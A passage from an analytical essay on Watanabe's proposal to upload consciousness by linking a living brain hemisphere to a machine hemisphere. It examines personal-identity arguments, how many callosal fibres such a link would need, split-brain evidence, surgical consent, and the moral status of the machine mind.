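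Wilkinson compares C to an early embryo that splits into identical twins, as about 1 in 200 do. Neither twin is numerically identical to the embryo or to the other twin. Asked whether the embryo survives, he answers, "Maybe. Yes, and also no." The comparison makes the logic easy to see, but unlike C, an early embryo has no future experiences to look forward to.

Watanabe could borrow a different example from Parfit, who imagines disconnecting his hemispheres during a physics exam, working on a problem in two ways at once, and then reuniting them. We would naturally say that one person sat the exam. C's successors also reunite, so perhaps he is one person whose mind divides for a while. This is plausible while both hybrids share a skull, but less so for two separate machines, since someone could switch off either one before the reunion.

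Wilkinson thinks it more useful to ask whether what matters to C persists, and suspects that asking whether C survives is the wrong question. On some views what matters does persist, provided that C's consciousness continues and his successors share his memories, preferences and ways of thinking. This idea also comes from Parfit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* explains that people commonly assume special concern for a future person makes sense only if that person will be oneself. Parfit's division case challenges this assumption. If Left alone would have preserved everything C cared about, Right's existence takes none of it away, even though it stops Left from being C.

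*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (2024) objects to relying on Parfit in this way. Supporters of uploading defend it by treating identity as just a pattern of psychological or physical characteristics. But on that view, if Parfit is right, survival no longer matters in the way that made them want to upload. This seems to me too strong an objection to C's choice.

 He may want someone to finish his work and recognise his children, and a successor with his memories and affections could do both.

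### Can one person continue as two?

Defenders of "branching identity" reply that C continues as both hybrids. In an essay on the website of Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes uploading research, Wiley considers uploads made while the original brain stays alive. Wiley argues that the stream of consciousness branches, so neither successor is a mere copy, whereas many people think the stream stays with the original body and the upload begins a new one.

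Hemispherectomy gives this view some support. A patient who loses either hemisphere continues with the other. Suppose surgeons instead separate the hemispheres and keep both alive. If the patient would have continued with the left hemisphere alone, it is odd that keeping the right one alive should change that. The same reasoning applies to the right hemisphere, so the patient seems to continue as both.

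The transitivity argument still holds, however, so this kind of continuation cannot be numerical identity between one person and two. The philosopher David Lewis preserved identity by saying that two people had shared a body all along, until they divided. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* rejects that account and relies on the distinction between a type and its tokens, such as a novel and its printed copies. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, which could have many instances, as a book has many copies. A patient would find this hard to accept. Burning one copy of a novel leaves the novel intact, but C presumably fears for the particular instance, which is what feels pain and expects to wake up tomorrow.

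Branching also weakens Watanabe's case against scanning, although this is an inference and not a published criticism of him. If a person can continue in several streams, a scan that reproduces C's psychology might start another of C's streams, and he would not need the surgery. Watanabe could reply that people continue only in streams that were once part of their own. But suppose a scan supplies all of C's memories and the machine then shares his consciousness for one second before he dies. By that rule C survives, but without that second he would be dead and the machine would be a different person. The machine would be almost the same either way, so Watanabe would have to explain why the second matters so much, or how long the sharing has to last.

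### The hemispheres that die

Even if C continues in the machine, his living hemispheres die. If doctors disconnected the interface while the hemisphere that controls speech was still working, that hemisphere could say that it was C and was about to die, and branching identity gives no reason to disbelieve it. Anaesthetising it beforehand would prevent it from experiencing its death, but it would still die.

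Blackmon argues that each hemisphere has a mind of its own even before surgery. He reasons that to experience the loss of a hemisphere, a subject must first experience interacting with it and later experience its absence. The subject cannot include the hemisphere it loses, so the earlier experience must have belonged to the surviving hemisphere, or part of it. Since either hemisphere could be the survivor, he concludes that an ordinary brain has at least a left mind, a right mind and a whole-brain mind. Blackmon draws the same conclusion from the Wada test, in which doctors anaesthetise one hemisphere at a time to find out what the other can do.

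The argument assumes much of its conclusion. When a pianist loses a finger, nobody infers that the rest of the pianist was a separate pianist all along, because the finger was part of the pianist. Similarly, the subject who loses a hemisphere may once have been the whole brain. Blackmon's reasoning also applies to a brain minus any one neuron, and he accepts that each brain therefore has billions of overlapping minds. This conflicts with IIT, which rules out overlapping consciousnesses.

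Blackmon was not writing about Watanabe, but if he is right, the upload does not save the minds of C's hemispheres. The left hemisphere's mind existed before the surgery and ends when its tissue dies. The neutral mind that was in the machine from the start continues, now with C's memories. Watanabe cannot easily dismiss this possibility. Research Features, presenting his case, says that people with intact brains "are not so far from" having two independent streams, and his test requires each hemisphere to generate its own experience. The more independent the hemispheres are, the less reason there is to think that the experience of one continues in the other after the first dies.

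Doctors could rehearse the last step with a version of the Wada test. They would anaesthetise the living hemisphere for a few minutes while the machine hemisphere kept running, then wake the living one and ask C what had happened. C might remember seeing and thinking throughout, and find that reassuring. But an unconscious machine could also record those minutes and pass the record on, so C's memory would not show that anyone had experienced them.

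### How much of C has to cross?

Watanabe told Tada that uploading transplants consciousness "including all of our memories, emotions, and so on". Research Features mentions only "a sufficient number of memories" and gives no figure. Suppose C's consciousness continues without a break but none of his memories cross. People with profound amnesia are still the same people to their families, but they keep their bodies and many of their habits, and the machine would have neither from C. If an unbroken stream of consciousness is enough for survival, the machine is still C, but by Wilkinson's standard little of what matters to C has persisted. Moving more memories would only partly solve the problem, because C's preferences and ways of thinking are not things he can recall.

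One definition of branching identity requires a successor to have at least half of the original's psychological structure, by analogy with people who live with one brain hemisphere. Nobody knows how to measure half a psychology, and it is hard to believe that the difference between 49 and 51 per cent would decide whether the original survives. Parfit does not need a cut-off, because he thinks what matters in survival can persist to a greater or lesser degree.

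C would have to decide without a settled answer. *Is it Rational to Choose Mind-uploading?* (Sato and Ota, 2024) reviews the debate over whether uploading is a rational choice if it might kill the person who chooses it. Koji Ota also leads *Dystopia Ethics*, the research programme that includes Watanabe's group. The group's KAKENHI summary lists the identity and continuity of the self among the questions it will study.

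In a simple version of the choice, p is the probability that C survives as an upload, V is the value to him of the life that follows, and L is the value of the life he gives up by having the surgery. Uploading is worthwhile if pV > L. If C would give up six months for a chance of twenty more years, and every year counts equally, p only has to exceed 2.5 per cent. A healthy person with decades to lose would need a much higher p.

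V may be the harder quantity to estimate. Sato and Ota also discuss recent work on uploading as a transformative experience, which C could not properly imagine beforehand, though they argue that he may still be able to decide rationally. Life in the machine could be worse than death, which would make V negative. And if Parfit is right, p is not the probability of some hidden fact about survival. Once C knew what would be in the machine and how it had got there, he would only have to decide how much he cared about it.

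## Can it be built, and should it be tried?

A Tokyo start-up, MinD in a Device (2019), announced three months after its founding that it aimed to upload human consciousness within 20 years. Watanabe had founded it with Tsubasa Nakamura, a former Toyota project manager, and was its technical adviser. The company planned to begin with an AI built around a generative model, which it said could be used to read medical scans, among other things. It named Fujitsu and Nagoya University as partners. Engineers would later convert the model into a spiking neural network and connect it to a living brain. The announcement didn't mention mapping a human brain, which Watanabe now treats as the first step, so the 20-year target seems to have been set for a shorter route than his present one.

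His later forecasts are hard to reconcile with that target. In 2022 he told Tada he hoped the interface alone would be achievable within 20 years, which could mean 2042, three years after the company's date for a complete upload. In Research Features he said the hardware might be ready "in a decade or so" if all went well. He thought tuning the simulated brain until it behaved like a mammal's would be harder, and he gave no date for that.

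Press coverage has done little to test these dates, because it consists mostly of interviews and promotional features. The Research Features piece, which a University of Tokyo page lists as "a commercial article", presents mind uploading as "on the cusp" of reality but also calls the work still theoretical. ResearchPod's *Are we on the verge of uploading human consciousness?* is a nearly word-for-word audio version. Tada built his interview around Dr. Gero, a *Dragon Ball* villain who turns himself into an android, and never asked what the operation might do to Watanabe's brain. The website Titans describes Watanabe's ideas as "not just fantasies". His company's announcement mentions "high praise" for his 2017 book without naming a reviewer.

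Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that also hopes to upload minds, faced harsher scrutiny when it posted a video of a simulated fly. In *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?*, Wright put the company's claims to Karl Friston, a sceptical neuroscientist. Watanabe's forecasts should also be put to sceptical neuroscientists.

### Two hundred million fibres

The usual figure for the corpus callosum is about 200 million fibres, a reasonable middle value among the estimates. Rosen and Halgren (2022), in *An estimation of the absolute number of axons*, multiplied its average cross-section, 689 square millimetres, by a density of 370,000 fibres per square millimetre that earlier researchers had measured under the microscope, and got about 260 million. A lower density from another microscope study would give 195 million, and a different method of tracing fibres in brain scans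 gave Rosen and Halgren only 110 million.

The implant that the company Neuralink first put into a person, in 2024, had 1,024 electrodes. If every fibre needs its own electrode, Watanabe's chip needs

200,000,000 ÷ 1,024 ≈ 195,000

times as many. If the number of electrodes doubled every year from 2024, it would reach 200 million around 2042, which happens to be the date Watanabe gave Tada. To get there by 2032, it would have to double about every five and a half months.

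Getting each electrode to work may be harder than fitting them all in. At Rosen and Halgren's density, the electrodes would have to sit about 1.6 thousandths of a millimetre apart. Some phone cameras already have 200 million pixels packed more tightly than that, but a pixel only has to register light, while an electrode has to stay in contact with one living fibre, pick up its faint signals and stimulate it without disturbing its neighbours. Heat is also a problem, because even if each channel used only a millionth of a watt, 200 million of them would give off 200 watts, about ten times the power the whole brain uses.

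Current interfaces also read from the brain much better than they write to it. Zohny and Savulescu mention two systems that turned brain signals into sentences at 62 and 78 words a minute. Their example of writing to the brain is BrainNet, a far cruder system tested in a 2019 experiment. Two people decided whether to rotate a block in a Tetris-like game, and a third received their decisions through magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex.

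Watanabe wants severed fibres to grow onto the chip's tissue coating, but nerve fibres in the adult brain regrow poorly. Even if the coating works, it may provide a connection in only one direction. Each fibre carries signals away from the cell it grew from. When a surgeon cuts it, the part still attached to that cell can survive and perhaps regrow, but the part beyond the cut dies. A living hemisphere could therefore grow its outgoing fibres onto the chip, which could read their signals, but it would lose the incoming fibres that carried signals from the other hemisphere.

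The chip could instead stimulate the outgoing fibres, sending impulses backwards to the cells they came from. Signals would then enter the hemisphere, but not through the contacts that the other hemisphere had used. This objection is an inference from basic neuroanatomy, not a published criticism of Watanabe. It matters for his test because he distinguishes his device from an ordinary visual implant by saying that it uses only the brain's normal connections between hemispheres. A chip that sent impulses backwards would be much more like an ordinary implant.

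### How few fibres might be enough

Watanabe may not need all 200 million fibres of the corpus callosum. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) tested four people after epilepsy surgery. The surgery had cut the whole corpus callosum in three of them. The fourth, BT, still had about a centimetre of the splenium, the part at the back. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) reports that BT's surgeon had meant to cut everything but stopped because a nearby artery was becoming congested.

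The splenium mainly connects visual areas, so the researchers expected BT's hemispheres to share visual information but not touch. However, BT showed no sign of disconnection on any test. In one test, the researchers touched a finger on one of the patient's hands, out of sight, and asked the patient to indicate the same finger on the other hand. BT was right 10 times out of 10. TJ, who had no callosum left, was right 4 times out of 30, although she scored 26 out of 26 when she answered with the hand they had touched. BT could also name objects placed in his left hand and tell whether the same number of fingers was shown on his left and right.

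Santander, Bekir and colleagues, in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, also found widespread coordination of brain activity between BT's hemispheres. Petrova (2025), in *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*, reports that this coordination looked nearly identical to that of 100 healthy adults, even though he had lost about 90 per cent of his callosum.

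Ten per cent of 200 million fibres is still 20 million, some 20,000 times the number of electrodes in Neuralink's first human implant. BT's case therefore makes the interface easier to build, but it would still be difficult. His remaining fibres were also his own and had never been cut. Bekir and colleagues first tested him almost six years after surgery, and they think his brain had probably reorganised itself around the remaining fibres. Earlier patients with only part of the splenium left did show some disconnection when researchers tested them within months. If a brain needs a long time to adapt to a narrow connection, a patient with six months to live may not have enough time. Michael Miller, one of the researchers, suspects that most of the adaptation happens in the first year.

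BT's case also suggests a precaution for Watanabe's test. If surgeons accidentally left a small strip of the callosum intact, the subject's own two hemispheres might still share a visual field, and Watanabe would mistakenly attribute this to the machine. He would need to show that the shared field disappears when the machine is switched off.

Koch thinks BT's centimetre preserves one mind, though coordinated behaviour alone would not prove this. In an abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), a symposium on split-brain research, he takes BT as support for IIT's prediction that a mind divides abruptly once too few fibres remain. If he is right, an interface just below the threshold would produce no merger at all. At the same symposium, Edward de Haan argued from evidence much like Pinto's that even a complete cut does not necessarily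 create two conscious agents.

### From a fly to a human hemisphere

The machine that the chip would connect to is even further off. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, which collects the views of six brain researchers at MIT, notes that hundreds of scientists took six years to map a fly's brain. Researchers expect the mouse brain to take another 10 to 15 years. Watanabe needs a map of a human brain, but unlike people who want to scan each patient, he could use a single donor's connectome for everyone.

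Progress could be faster than these estimates. Jeffrey Brown, one of the six, is building AI agents to help trace the brain's wiring, and Eon predicts it will simulate a whole mouse brain within two years. Wright doubts this, pointing out that researchers needed nine years to map just the visual system of a mouse.

Scientists have long had the full wiring diagram of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, but still cannot reproduce its brain activity in a computer. Davy Deng, another of the MIT researchers, concludes that wiring alone does not contain enough information to do so. He wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves. Watanabe agrees that wiring is not enough, but expects training to supply the rest.

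His group's two fruit-fly models test that idea on a small scale. One is the autoencoder that recovered the behaviour of motion-sensitive cells. The other, which appears on the University of Tokyo list, is a model of the fly's optic lobe, the visual part of its brain, that learns by predicting future input. It is similar to the generative model that Watanabe suspects produces consciousness. Ila Fiete, who leads a computational neuroscience centre at MIT, sees promise in other work that combines connectomes with training.

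Simulating a human hemisphere would be a much larger task. The fly connectome in Eon's simulation has about 125,000 neurons. Rosen and Halgren use a figure of 11.5 billion for the human cortex's pyramidal cells, the main type that sends long-range signals, so one hemisphere has about 46,000 pyramidal cells for every neuron in the fly connectome. The result would also be harder to check. Watanabe's group could tell that its fly model had learned something realistic because biologists already knew what the motion-sensitive cells do. Fiete points out that nobody knows what most circuits in a whole brain do.

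Several neuroscientists doubt that anyone will upload a mind soon, though none of those quoted here was responding to Watanabe. Dobromir Rahnev, who studies perception, expects uploading to work eventually, but in Georgia Tech's *Can You Upload a Human Mind Into a Computer?* (2025), he writes that he would be "shocked" if it worked within 100 years. He was considering methods that copy a whole brain or replace its neurons one at a time, so his estimate doesn't directly apply to Watanabe's method. The estimate could also prove far too cautious if AI greatly speeds up brain research.

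Friston thinks the human connectome is too complex ever to simulate fully, because its connections change constantly. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to copy a particular person at a particular moment, but less so for Watanabe, who needs only a typical layout and intends to set the connection strengths by training. Rahnev says researchers can't yet replace even one real neuron with an artificial one. This is more worrying for Watanabe, since he wants to replace half a brain.

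### Operating on a healthy brain

Callosotomy is now a rare, last-resort surgery for severe epilepsy. Among the patients Bekir and colleagues tested, a complete cut ended the seizures of two and reduced the third's sudden falls by 20 per cent, but it left all three with impairments. When TJ held an object in her left hand, she said she felt nothing, although she could show with her left thumb exactly where someone had touched that hand. She could copy gestures with that hand but often failed to make them when asked in words.

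A healthy volunteer would risk the same losses with no seizures to cure. The damage might also be worse, because Watanabe would cut the anterior and posterior commissures, which surgeons had left intact in all four patients. The volunteer could not withdraw the way a drug trial participant can, because nobody can reconnect the 200 million severed fibres. At best, the chip might relay signals directly between the living hemispheres after researchers had switched off the machines, but only if the interface itself worked.

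Watanabe intends to take this risk himself, after experiments on animals. He understands the plan better than any other volunteer could, which makes his consent unusually well informed. But his career and a company's founding idea depend on the result, and a surgeon would still have to agree to injure a healthy man. People who already need a complete callosotomy would be better first candidates, because they would lose the corpus callosum anyway. Their added risks would be the chip and the cuts to the two commissures. But BT's falls decreased by 98 per cent without a complete cut, and if other patients do as well, fewer of them will have a medical reason to lose the last centimetre.

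Consent becomes more complicated if Watanabe is right that splitting a brain turns one stream of consciousness into two, because only one of them may be able to speak. Zohny and Savulescu recall a boy whose separated hemispheres were asked what he wanted to be, and the left answered a draftsman while the right answered a racing driver. Similarly, one hemisphere in Watanabe's experiment might want to continue while the other wanted to stop. Researchers would at least have to give the silent hemisphere a way to object, perhaps with the hand it controls.

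Zohny and Savulescu discuss linking the minds of two consenting people and explicitly set AI aside, but some of their concerns apply here. A person might leave instructions to end the link if it changed their values too much, but then like their new values and refuse. They compare this to someone whose personality changes after deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease and who does not want doctors to reverse it. They conclude that advance instructions are poorly suited to such cases. They also think a rapid merger could amount to the death of an existing psychological identity, whereas a gradual one might preserve it. That favours transferring memories slowly, if the patient has time.

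Animals can't consent to these experiments, which would involve cutting healthy brains, and they couldn't describe a shared visual field afterwards. The experiments could still show whether fibres grow onto the chip and whether it causes infection or seizures. Those tests don't require a conscious machine, so researchers could try the interface in a few animals before anyone built one. A full rehearsal would need a machine hemisphere based on the animal's own species. If the mouse connectome does take another 10 to 15 years, that rehearsal could hardly begin before the mid-2030s.

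### The mind already in the machine

Watanabe expects the machine to have a "neutral" consciousness of its own before it receives anyone's memories. Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, argues that a conscious AI would have moral status, could suffer and might have rights. He thinks consciousness probably depends on life rather than computation, but he still considers it a bad idea to try to create conscious machines. He was writing about AI in general, but his objection applies to Watanabe, who wants to create a conscious machine deliberately.

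The neutral mind would fare badly by Zohny and Savulescu's standards. They consider it a harm when one mind in a merger dominates the other, and they think nobody should have to go on sharing experiences against their will. Watanabe's procedure works as intended only if the patient's memories and personality come to dominate. The neutral mind cannot agree to this before it exists, and any later agreement would come from a mind its makers had trained for the purpose. Watanabe could reply that a mind with no memories or plans has little to lose and would benefit from gaining a human life. That is plausible if the neutral mind is as blank as he supposes, but a network that has learned about the world from "a life's worth of video" might already have preferences.

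The network might also suffer long before the operation. Rahnev notes that people regard sensory deprivation as torture, and that even small distortions in a simulated world could do serious mental harm. A network that received only video, with no body, might be in a similar condition. "Analysis by synthesis" multiplies the problem because it involves building many versions and discarding those that fail. Since Watanabe believes that only his test can detect consciousness, his researchers wouldn't know during training whether a network was conscious and needed protection.

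Watanabe has thought more about the danger to people than about the danger to the machine. He told Tada that even a slight mistake could let in an "evil consciousness", and suggested that conscious machines should follow Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. But these laws cannot be what keeps uploaded minds safe for others, because the second would require an uploaded patient to obey orders from any human, and the third would allow the patient to protect their own existence only when this did not conflict with such an order.

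If the machine is conscious, it has interests of its own. Watanabe can't avoid this issue by supposing that the machine is unconscious, because then the patient would not survive in it and the procedure would lose its main benefit.

### Reasons to go ahead

There is still a good case for continuing, at least with the early stages. People who are dying might reasonably accept a large risk for a chance of survival. A chip that could reconnect severed hemispheres would help callosotomy patients even if nobody used it for uploading, and Research Features suggests it might one day treat dementia. Brown thinks serious work on brain emulation forces neuroscientists to confront some of their hardest problems. He also warns that careless work could lead people to give up their health for a digital model that is not really them.

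Fiete believes that people will pursue the idea whatever anyone says, and hopes they will build guardrails around it. If she is right, it is better for careful researchers to do the work in public than for a company to do it for customers who are desperate to live. This argument supports openness and oversight, but it does not justify any particular operation.

Most of the next steps don't require a human volunteer or a human-sized network. Researchers can train better models of the fly and test whether cut fibres will grow onto a chip without settling what consciousness is. The first decision that depends on that question would come before any surgery, because if Watanabe's theory is correct, training the first full-scale network may create a conscious mind. Researchers ought to decide before that training what they would owe the mind if the upload never took place.
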